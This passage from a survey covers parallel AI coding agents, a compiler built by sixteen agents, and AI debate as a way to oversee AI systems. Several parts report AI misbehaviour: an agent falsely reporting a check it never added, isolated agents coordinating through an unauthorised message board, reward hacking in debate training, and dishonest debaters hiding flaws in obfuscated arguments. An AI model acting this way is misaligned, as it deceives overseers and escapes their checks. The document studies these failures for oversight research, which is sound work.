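| In parallel, with a shared message file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
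| In parallel, with inboxes and agreed checkpoints | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| In parallel, with messages and each other's task | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Local checks would have missed most of the drop on conflicting pairs. With two unaware agents, the first agent's change passed its own tests in 68% of pairs, the second's passed in 92%, and at least one passed in 98%. Both therefore passed in 62% of pairs, the same share that a single agent solved, but the merged program passed all the tests in only 16%.

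Better local checks did not close this gap. When each agent could run the hidden tests for its own task, both changes passed them in 98% of conflicting pairs, yet the merged program passed in only 38%. A single agent with access to all the tests solved 98%, so the tasks were not too hard.

Most of these failures were easy to notice. Across the parallel arrangements, 58% of the failures on conflicting pairs involved two changes that each passed their own tests, and Git reported a merge conflict in 98% of those cases. Failures on complementary pairs were harder to detect. In 53% of them, the changes merged without a warning but were inconsistent in a name, a function's arguments or the form of the data.

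ParallACT doesn't measure how common such failures are either, because Mediratta and colleagues kept a conflicting pair only if merging two correct but separate solutions failed. They summarise the Django study as finding interference in most tasks, but that is true only of its constructed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the weakest of the ten models in BOBA-Bench, and newer models may coordinate better. But six combinations of agent software and open-weight models showed the same pattern. On average, they solved 60% of conflicting pairs with one agent and 19% with two unaware agents. For complementary pairs, the averages were 72% with one agent and 53% with two.

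### Why messages helped so little

In ParallACT, agents talked about the shared code in 88% of the conversations about conflicting pairs and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. But they mostly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and agents read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. This may explain why messages worked much better in the Django experiment, where the agent was told about a change that was already complete.

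Telling each agent the other's task helped far more, apparently because the agents then decided who would write the disputed code. They made such a decision in 85% of conversations about conflicting pairs. Runs with a decision succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which loses the benefit of having two agents.

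Letting the agents work one after the other recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as two agents unaware of each other. However, the work takes longer, and the second agent inherits any mistakes the first has made, as in BOBA-Bench. When agents could also see the history of earlier edits, they overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of hand-overs, compared with 15% without the history. The transcripts suggest that they often mistook that work for a failed attempt at their own task.

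Agents also have to agree on the right things. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents, running on older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, add different features to the same code. Letting the agents message each other reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use.

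In another case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have noticed because it had no access to the agent's files. Khatua and colleagues therefore suggest that agents exchange something their partners can check, such as the exact name and arguments of a function, which would be a small contract.

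### Missing contracts in larger teams

Many coding products now let a main agent divide a task among sub-agents. The main agent knows the whole task, so it can write the contracts before the others start. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,062 runs by three such products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the runs.

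Only five of the 804 were missing contracts. In one, sub-agents were rebuilding a Python file-handling library. One sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a whole number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first test of the combined library produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the two versions.

Sub-agents overwrote each other's files far more often, in 213 cases. In 16 others, no agent was responsible for a necessary part of the work. For example, a main agent assigned five sub-agents to the parsers, documentation and other parts of a library, but none to its central module. The finished package passed none of the official tests. No check of any single assignment could have found the omission, because the error was in the plan.

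Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) consider contracts a bigger problem. For *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, they had teams of agents build ten web applications under ten forms of organisation, and they concluded that the main obstacles are incomplete integration and contracts between agents. Their counts only partly support this. Missing features and incomplete logic made up 56% of 1,440 failed checks, while faulty connections between parts made up only 2.6%.

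But a single broken contract can affect many other checks. If one agent's login function fails, nobody can test the friend requests or group chats that other agents wrote, even if that code is correct. Such chains accounted for 11% of failed checks and appeared in 39% of runs. In one run, a single fault made 14 later checks impossible. So counting contract failures one by one, as Li and colleagues do, can understate their effect.

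Ren and colleagues' comparison of team structures also supports settling requirements early. Teams that turned the requirements into tests before writing code averaged 83.3 out of 100, compared with 73.5 for teams that wrote code separately and reviewed it before merging. Teams whose agents changed roles after each round also averaged 83.3, so writing tests first is not the only approach that works.

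When sub-agents write separate modules, progress on those modules can overstate progress on the whole program. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents on two benchmarks. On the benchmark that tests each module separately, teams passed 47% of tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for a single agent. By the end, teams passed 71% and the single agent passed 68%. On the benchmark that tests the whole program, teams had no early lead, because no test could pass until the main agent had written the file that connects the modules.

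In Lyu and colleagues' main comparisons, sub-agents raised the final score by about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The advantage was larger on difficult programs, but they also found that dividing the code can break it where modules depend closely on one another. Li and colleagues found that the average benefit grew with program size, and that token use was 1.4 to 3.3 times that of a single agent.

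### From two agents to many

A team of 20 agents has 190 pairs that could interfere, but almost all the evidence about interference comes from single pairs. The exception is a small experiment by Khatua and colleagues on 46 tasks. The table compares its results with two simple predictions based on the result for two agents. One assumes that agents succeed or fail independently, and the other assumes that pairs do.

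| Agents | Pairs | Measured success | Predicted from agents | Predicted from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 6 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% |

Each additional agent reduced success by about a third. This drop is larger than it would be if only the number of agents mattered, but much smaller than if every pair of agents added an independent risk. With so few tasks and agents, we can't tell what would happen in a team of twenty.

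Checking every pair of changes would still not be enough. Xia and colleagues point out that some failures may occur only when three or more changes are combined, as when several small delays add up to a slow page.

Testing the merged program covers all these combinations at once, but when a test fails, somebody has to find out which changes caused the failure. Merging the changes one at a time and rerunning all the tests so far makes this easier, but the number of test runs grows quadratically, as in a chain of requests.

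A fixed interface can reduce the number of checks to one per agent, or 20 checks for 20 agents. In the price example, the contract could allow only the existing update function to write prices to the database. A checker would review each agent's change separately and reject any other code that writes prices. The bulk update would then have to call the existing function for each price. Because that function also clears the cache, the contract doesn't need to mention the cache.

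This works only if somebody has written the right contract before the work begins. When agents invent rules as they go, they have to tell one another about them. If each of 20 agents sends one message to every other agent, that makes 380 messages. At 130 tokens each, about the length of the messages in one of Xia and colleagues' experiments, that is only about 50,000 tokens.

With 1,000 agents, however, each would have to read about 130,000 tokens of messages. In ParallACT, a single agent used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 to 230,000 tokens for each task, so an agent could use as many tokens reading about other agents' changes as making its own. The agents would also have to read the messages in time to act on them.

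A central planner avoids most of these messages by giving each agent only the rules that affect its work. In ParallACT, a main agent that knew both tasks and delegated each to a sub-agent solved 58% of conflicting pairs and 77% of complementary ones, close to a single agent's results. Mediratta and colleagues object that in a large company, thousands of people make separate requests, and one planner can't handle them all. If the planner has to compare each new request with every earlier one, the work again grows quadratically with the number of requests. It stays linear only if the planner can compare each request with an interface that doesn't grow as requests are added.

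A planner's mistake can also ruin the work of every sub-agent. Li and colleagues describe a main agent that had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It wrote the common code and the shared interface, then assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and told each to compare its results with the original program. The division was sensible, and the original program supplied the correct output for every part. But the main agent waited for all 20 to finish, assuming they had two hours. When time ran out, only two had reported back, and no agent had combined the parts or tested the result. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

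Finally, one check per agent assumes that agents affect each other only through the interface, which is not always true. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been coordinating through an unauthorised message board.

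## A C compiler written by sixteen agents: making one large test divisible

Agents working in parallel need little coordination when each can pick a different failing test and fix its cause. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 began this way in an Anthropic project to write a C *compiler*, a program that translates code written in the programming language C into instructions for a processor. They then reached a test that they could not divide among themselves. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, described it in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

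Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler, with some help from an existing one, can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families.

### Hundreds of small tests, then one large one

Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared project, so the others would choose something else. There was no planner, and the agents had no other way to exchange messages. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because an agent with a faulty test solves the wrong problem.

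Compiler test suites contain hundreds of short programs with known results, and agents can work on different failures at the same time. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had a different sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the agent could tell when a change had broken something. Together, sixteen 10% samples cover about four-fifths of the tests.

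Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a blog post by a developer of commercial compilers, estimates how many attempts such division saves. The compiler has 351 files. If a model gets each file right 90% of the time, it gets all of them right about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. It gets a whole group of 11 files right 31% of the time, so 13 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct version of the group. Doing this for 32 groups takes 416 attempts. As with Simon's faulty safe, this works only if each group has a test that distinguishes a correct version from an incorrect one.

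Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel and got stuck. The kernel works only if the compiler handles thousands of files correctly, and a crash does not show which file was compiled incorrectly. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

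### Mixing two compilers in one kernel

Carlini's solution used GCC, a compiler that people have been developing since 1987 and that builds Linux correctly. A compiler translates a C program one file at a time, and another program, the *linker*, joins the results. One kernel can therefore contain files from both compilers. The search for a bug goes like this:

1. Compile most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler.
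2. Link the files and see whether the kernel works.
3. If it works, the fault lies outside the selection, so try a different one.
4. If it fails, recompile half of the selection with GCC and test again. If the kernel now works, the fault is in that half. If it still fails, there is a fault in the other half.
5. Repeat until one file is left.

Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler miscompiles one of them. Each build halves the number of files that could be the miscompiled one, so ten builds are enough to find it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

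Small selections also give the agents different work. Suppose the new compiler gets 50 of the 1,000 files wrong. If it compiles the whole kernel, every agent sees the same crash. A random selection of 20 files contains one bad file on average, and usually a different one for each agent. Just over a third of the selections contain no bad files, so those builds are wasted.

The files the two compilers produce fit together only because both follow the same written conventions for how functions receive their inputs and how data is arranged in memory. These conventions serve as a contract between the compilers and existed long before the project.

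### Files that fail only in pairs

After each file compiled by the agents' compiler worked with the rest compiled by GCC, Carlini still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. He gives no example, but memory use could cause such a failure. The kernel has a small, fixed area of memory for functions' temporary values. If functions in two files each use more of it than GCC's versions would, the kernel may run out of space only when one calls the other.

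A kernel of 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs, but finding a failing pair doesn't require listing them all. A random half of the files includes both files in a given pair about a quarter of the time, so it takes four builds on average to get one that fails. The chance that twenty builds all miss the pair is about 0.3%.

A more systematic search finds the pair itself in about 20 builds. It puts the files in a fixed order and compiles the first 500 with the new compiler. If the kernel fails, both members of the pair are among those 500, and if it works, at least one comes later. Ten such builds find the shortest run of files, starting from the first, that makes the kernel fail. The last file in that run must be one member of the pair. With that file always compiled by the new compiler, ten more builds find the other.

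| Cause of the failure | Possible causes among 1,000 files | Builds needed |
|---|---|---|
| One file | 1,000 | 10 |
| Two files together | 499,500 | 20 |
| Three files together | 166,167,000 | 30 |

The calculation assumes there is only one fault and that compiling more files with the new compiler never hides it. It also helps that most software failures seem to need only a few conditions, as in the NASA data.

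Each build covers the whole kernel, so if build time is proportional to the number of files, n, the time to find one bad file grows as n log n. A tester can reduce this by compiling every file once with each compiler and keeping both versions. Each new mixture then only has to be linked and booted.

### The best and worst cases of delta debugging

Carlini found the pairs with *delta debugging*, a method that *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes for reducing any failing input to the parts needed to cause the failure. It splits the input in half and tests each half. If one half fails by itself, the search continues there. If neither does, the method splits the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, as well as the input without that piece. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear. The result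 may not be the smallest failing input, because finding that could require testing all 2ⁿ subsets of an input with n elements.

In the best case, a single element causes the failure and every test that includes it fails. The method then needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or about 20 for 1,000 files. In the worst case, nearly every test is inconclusive and the method can remove only one element at a time. It then needs n² + 3n tests, or 1,003,000 for 1,000 files, which is about twice the number of pairs of files.

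Zeller and Hildebrandt's own examples vary almost as much. A web page of 896 lines crashed the Mozilla browser, and 57 tests reduced it to one line. A C program of 755 characters crashed GCC. Two tests cut it to 188 characters, but reaching 77 characters took another 731 tests, because removing a few characters from a C program usually makes it invalid. In a kernel, almost any mixture of files from the two compilers should link, so most tests have a clear result.

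The search is faster when there is a working case to compare with. The method can then add parts to the working case as well as remove them from the failing one, until the two cases differ in a single element. On the remaining line of the web page, this took 7 tests, while cutting down the failing line alone took 26. For Carlini's agents, the working case was the kernel built by GCC.

### What a new product lacks

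It is easy to see that a kernel does not start. The agents could also find out why, because GCC provided a correct replacement for every part. A new product has no such replacements. If the candle shop loses orders, nobody can swap in a correct basket from another shop to see whether the problem goes away, because that basket would not fit.

An earlier version of the same product can sometimes take GCC's place. Zeller and Hildebrandt had already used delta debugging to find which change to a program made it fail, with a tool called WYNOT ("Worked Yesterday, NOt Today"). But this method finds only regressions, so it cannot help with a feature that never worked.

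Even with GCC, the search finds only faults that the final test reveals. For example, a faulty printer driver passes if the test doesn't involve printing.

### What the tests did not secure

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, as in BOBA-Bench. Carlini made the agents test every change more strictly, but his attempts to remove the compiler's last limitations still frequently broke something that had worked.

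One of those limitations involves a global property, total code size. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler can produce correct code for it, but the result is more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for this stage, which Carlini calls cheating.

The compiled programs are also slow. Even with all its optimisations on, the new compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of them off. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compiled SQLite with both and ran the same 42 database operations. The new compiler's build gave correct results but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds GCC's build took.

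One query accounts for about 98% of that time, and without it the slowdown is only about 15-fold. harshanu.space attributes the delay to a slow loop that the query repeats about a billion times, but GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for that many repetitions. The new version therefore probably took a different and much longer route to the same answer. If so, the compiler made an error that comparing results cannot reveal.

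The same test found an integration error in the kernel. The new compiler translated all 2,844 C files without reporting an error, but linking them produced about 40,784 errors, because the compiler had written faulty entries in tables that connect the files. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's linker and its *assembler*, the program that turns a compiler's output into machine code. He had described the project's own versions as buggy, so using GCC's may explain why his kernel worked.

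Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, compared the compilers on eight standard test programs and three processors. Programs built with the new compiler lost more than 70% of their performance on average. One of them always crashed on the Arm processor.

The compiler also accepts many programs that it should reject. Shape of Code found that it handles rarely used features of C but allows arithmetic on a whole record, which makes no sense. Shape of Code attributes this to the model's training data, which is mostly valid code. The tests probably contributed too, because building working programs doesn't test whether a compiler rejects faulty ones.

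Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reached a similar view from the source code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" and is impressed that the agents kept the whole design coherent. But he thinks several choices served to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its tests. This fits an early bug report that, on newly installed versions of Linux, the compiler failed on the example in its instructions, a program that prints a greeting, because it looked for two standard files in the wrong place.

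### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Carlini's project with a newer Claude, so we have no direct test of whether its compiler could produce fast code or fit the 16-bit stage into 32 kilobytes. Other, smaller projects have overcome some of the original's limits.

In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 write a small operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. The agent spent 6.2 hours on these tools. They handle only the parts of C that the project needs, and the kernel has about 5,000 lines, compared with millions in Linux.

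The agent also used a check that needs no trusted reference. GCC first compiled the new tools. Those tools then compiled their own source code, and the resulting tools compiled it again. If the compiler works, the last two versions should be identical, and they were. But a compiler can pass this check and still get other programs wrong, so the agent also ran a test that started the whole system and typed commands, which caught a compiler error that made every typed "b" act as a backspace.

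Of the 113 defects in the system, 45 produced no error message. One stayed hidden because programs wrote and read their lists with the same wrong formula, so the two errors cancelled out. It was discovered when a program tried to read a list that Linux had written. Another 12 defects were in the tests and test tools, and some checks reported success after a step had failed.

In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash write a C compiler of about 220,000 lines. The model calls cost $44, less than a four-hundredth of what Carlini spent. As one check, they compared the results of 100 randomly generated programs with those from Clang. At first 61 passed. After repairs 93 passed, and the other seven timed out with both compilers. All 93 still passed after a later revision.

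Random programs are a partial answer to Lattner's objection, because a generator can keep producing tests the agents have never seen. But Huang and colleagues measured the repairs on the same 100 programs that exposed the errors, so the score does not show how the compiler would do on new ones. Their tests of real software included SQLite and a compression library, both far smaller than Linux.

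## Debate between AI systems: checking one path through a long argument

Carlini's method could find one bad file among 1,000 in ten builds because each build showed which half contained the fault. Many questions have no such test. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of AI debate, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but wrote New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. To trust a law that an AI had written, people would need expert lawyers to check the whole text.

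*Factored cognition* means splitting a question into smaller and smaller subquestions until a person can judge each one without seeing the rest. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed supervising AI systems this way in 2018. If a judge had to answer every subquestion, the work would still grow at least in proportion to the number of subquestions. In the same year, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, which avoids most of that work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge examines only the point they end up disputing.

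### How an opponent shortens the search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large change to a program. One AI wrote the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the coder defends the function by tracing its steps. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version. A human judge can now settle the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the program.

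Suppose an argument has 1,000 final steps and one of them is wrong. The debaters repeatedly split the argument in half, and an opponent who knows the flaw's location always chooses the half that contains it. After ten choices, only one step is left for the judge to check. A judge who checked ten steps at random would find the flaw 1% of the time.

| Final steps | Choices by an opponent who knows the flaw | Chance that ten random checks find it |
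|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 30 | 0.000001% |

This is far better than linear growth, but it only works if the opponent knows where the flaw is. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate lets a judge with limited computing power decide much harder problems, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

A simpler kind of debate is available for debaters with limited computing power. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a human judge checks that step. The judge therefore checks at most one step, however long the argument is. However, the first debater has to write every step in a form that people can judge, and an AI may use shortcuts that people can't follow. If the AI needs 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, the full argument has a million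 steps. A debate in two stages would need only about 2,000, because the opponent would choose one of the AI's steps and the debater would explain only that one. The opponent still has to know which step to choose.

### What happened when people debated

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. They found several strategies that let a dishonest debater win, and changed the rules to block these strategies. For example, some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules required each side to state a list of claims, and the next round was about one of those claims.

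Other debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose the most convenient meaning. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano suggested saving a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy, which has no record of the later debate and so can't adjust its answers to fit it.

Scoring debaters on how often they won also favored overconfidence. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%, the dishonest one looks better in 98% of cases. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead.

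They found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong somewhere, although neither can say where. A debater can construct one without knowing much about the subject:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may be wrong.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
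3. Argue that this claim supports the answer.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, and repeat.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending a true claim or relying on so many false claims that a false conclusion is easy to support. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments could be made about every physics question they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

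### A flaw that nobody can find

Prime numbers provide the clearest example. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 can't be prime. This shows that 15 has factors without finding 3 or 5. Computers can run more reliable versions of this test on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers on an ordinary computer.

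Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, has no factors. It splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to know which one to dispute at every split, it would have to factor the number. If it guesses, it will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will find that the dishonest debater was right about that range.

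The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain an error but that it can't say where. Both debaters are then making the same claim about each other's arguments.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that errors in the proof are much easier to find than factors. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and could fail at many points. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each already contained about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it, which they considered unrealistic.

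Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and a judge checks ten of them at random. If one step is wrong, the judge will still find no error 99% of the time, just as with an honest argument. To have a 95% chance of finding a single flaw, the judge has to check 950 steps. The number of checks again grows in proportion to the argument's length, so the debate saves almost no work.

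Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it stays valid unless many steps are wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out a research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

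### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one solution in June 2025. In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong:

1. The *prover* gives an answer and splits it into a few smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
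3. The prover chooses a claim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits this claim into parts, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
5. If the new probabilities imply a different value for the claim, the prover gains points if it predicted the direction of the change and loses points if it predicted the opposite.
6. They repeat this until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. The judge's decision then takes the place of the new probabilities.

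The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a false claim depends on ten parts, each part on ten smaller parts, and each smaller part on ten final steps. One of the 1,000 final steps is wrong, but neither side knows which. The estimator says that the claim is false because exactly one of its ten parts is wrong, and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover chooses, the estimator gives its smaller parts 99% each, and the final steps below them 99.9% each. These estimates are consistent and as accurate as anyone can make them. The prover can't predict an error in them, so it gains nothing on average, and the estimator wins without finding the wrong step.

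### Why true claims need a stable argument

The same strategy also works against some true claims. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. Its first estimate is completely wrong, yet the judge finds only that it gave a true step a probability of 99.9%. If the last round is worth at most one point, the honest prover gains 0.001 points.

Whether the estimator benefits from lying depends on how the rules weight the rounds. If each round is worth four times as much as the one before, the reward at the start is 1/256, or about 0.004 points, and by lying the estimator loses only 0.001 points instead of 0.004. If each round is worth ten times as much, the reward at the start is only 0.0001 points, so the estimator no longer gains by lying. But the amounts are then so small that detecting them in training takes a very large number of debates.

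Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument. If the probability of each part is wrong by at most some small amount, the probability of the main claim must be wrong by no more than ρ times that amount. A claim that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10, while one that needs only a majority of many studies has a ρ of about 4 if two-thirds of them support it.

They prove two things:

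- An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every question that comes up in it, earns at least a certain reward whatever the estimator does.
- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward below that level and needs only somewhat more computing power, even if the argument is unstable.

So true claims need stability to win, but false claims can lose without it. If the prover knows a true answer but has only fragile arguments for it, the answer loses the debate, and the protocol is safe but not useful for that question.

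The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so a judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. By the paper's formula, going from three parts to ten multiplies it by about seven million. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires knowing the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who then joined the paper found and corrected it.

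### A limit on what debate can save

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. The opponent can show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the first debater loses, or it can choose a part at random and continue there. It doesn't need to estimate probabilities. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

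Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says that 66 papers support the claim, it can only be false if at least 17 of those 66 don't. If it is false, checking one of the 66 at random therefore exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, it can be false even if just one of them doesn't, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

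The table shows what happens if every claim depends on its parts in the same way through three splits.

| What each claim depends on | Final claims | Debates needed on average to catch a lie (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parts, all of which must be true | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 parts, with 50 said to be true | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| A majority of 99 parts, with 66 said to be true | 970,299 | about 60 |

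The work of checking grows much more slowly than the argument's length when there is plenty of spare evidence, but linearly with the number of final claims when every part has to be true.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only way to find the flaw is to ask for human judgments. Interactive proofs, which are related to the PCPs used for formal proofs, avoid this limit because they use the exact rules behind each check. Doing the same for human judgment would require access to the exact rules by which people's minds reach their judgments. The limit might also not apply if the opponent has useful knowledge of its own about where errors are likely, but we don't yet know whether a protocol can exploit such knowledge.

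### How common are unstable arguments?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the 2025 protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments five years earlier, replied that the technical work was impressive but should not change people's minds much about how serious the problem is. She wrote that the protocol didn't solve her original examples. It was always possible to stop dishonest arguments from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was to let honest arguments of the same kind win.

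Irving agreed with her assessment. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, thought the result should matter more to people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only true claims. To him, the practical question was how much it would take to make models more reliable through debate.

When Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument, Barnes answered that the definition excludes any argument in which errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step. Much of the work in earlier sections relies on arguments of this kind. In the candle shop, the claim "no customer can see another's order" is false if even one route is left open. The claim "most customers find the descriptions clear" could rest on many separate interviews, and a few bad ones wouldn't change the conclusion.

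For formal mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit Lean proofs and use debate only for less exact claims. For code, they suggest that the prover supply so many tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. That would make the argument more stable, but the tests could still miss a rare leak between customers.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a method similar to majority voting can make an argument stable if its basic claims have enough independent evidence. As with votes by language models, the difficulty is independence, since three studies that use the same faulty data count as only one piece of evidence. They leave open how often people can find independent evidence in practice, and whether a judge can recognise it.

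Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most questions or because a short, stable argument usually exists for anything the debaters know. Her own debaters might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent evidence. But she also gave a counterexample from Christiano, in which a model might learn to translate a language without any example translations and then have no short argument for why a translation is right. She also hoped for a protocol that recognises when debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one, as with the proof that the prime number test works.

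Nobody in the discussion had data on how common unstable arguments are. Irving thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau suggested a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

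A forum user also asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar, and that a stronger prover could hide flaws from a weaker estimator. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as believing pleasant claims more easily. Irving acknowledged that this could break the method and called it a big issue.

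### Experiments with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and questions about long texts. The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, and the smaller claims it made often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

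Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach a model, and they say that size alone doesn't explain it. But they acknowledge that their models and debates were too small to test obfuscation. Since the models couldn't split a claim sensibly, the experiment provides little evidence about how a current model would do.

A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, and the judge remained reliable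 for much longer.

The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the model was rewarded using the true answers. The gain from debate is small, but the lasting accuracy matters more, because nobody can tell when to stop training on a task without known answers. The success also depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

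Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who instead questioned a single AI that argued for one side did not improve.

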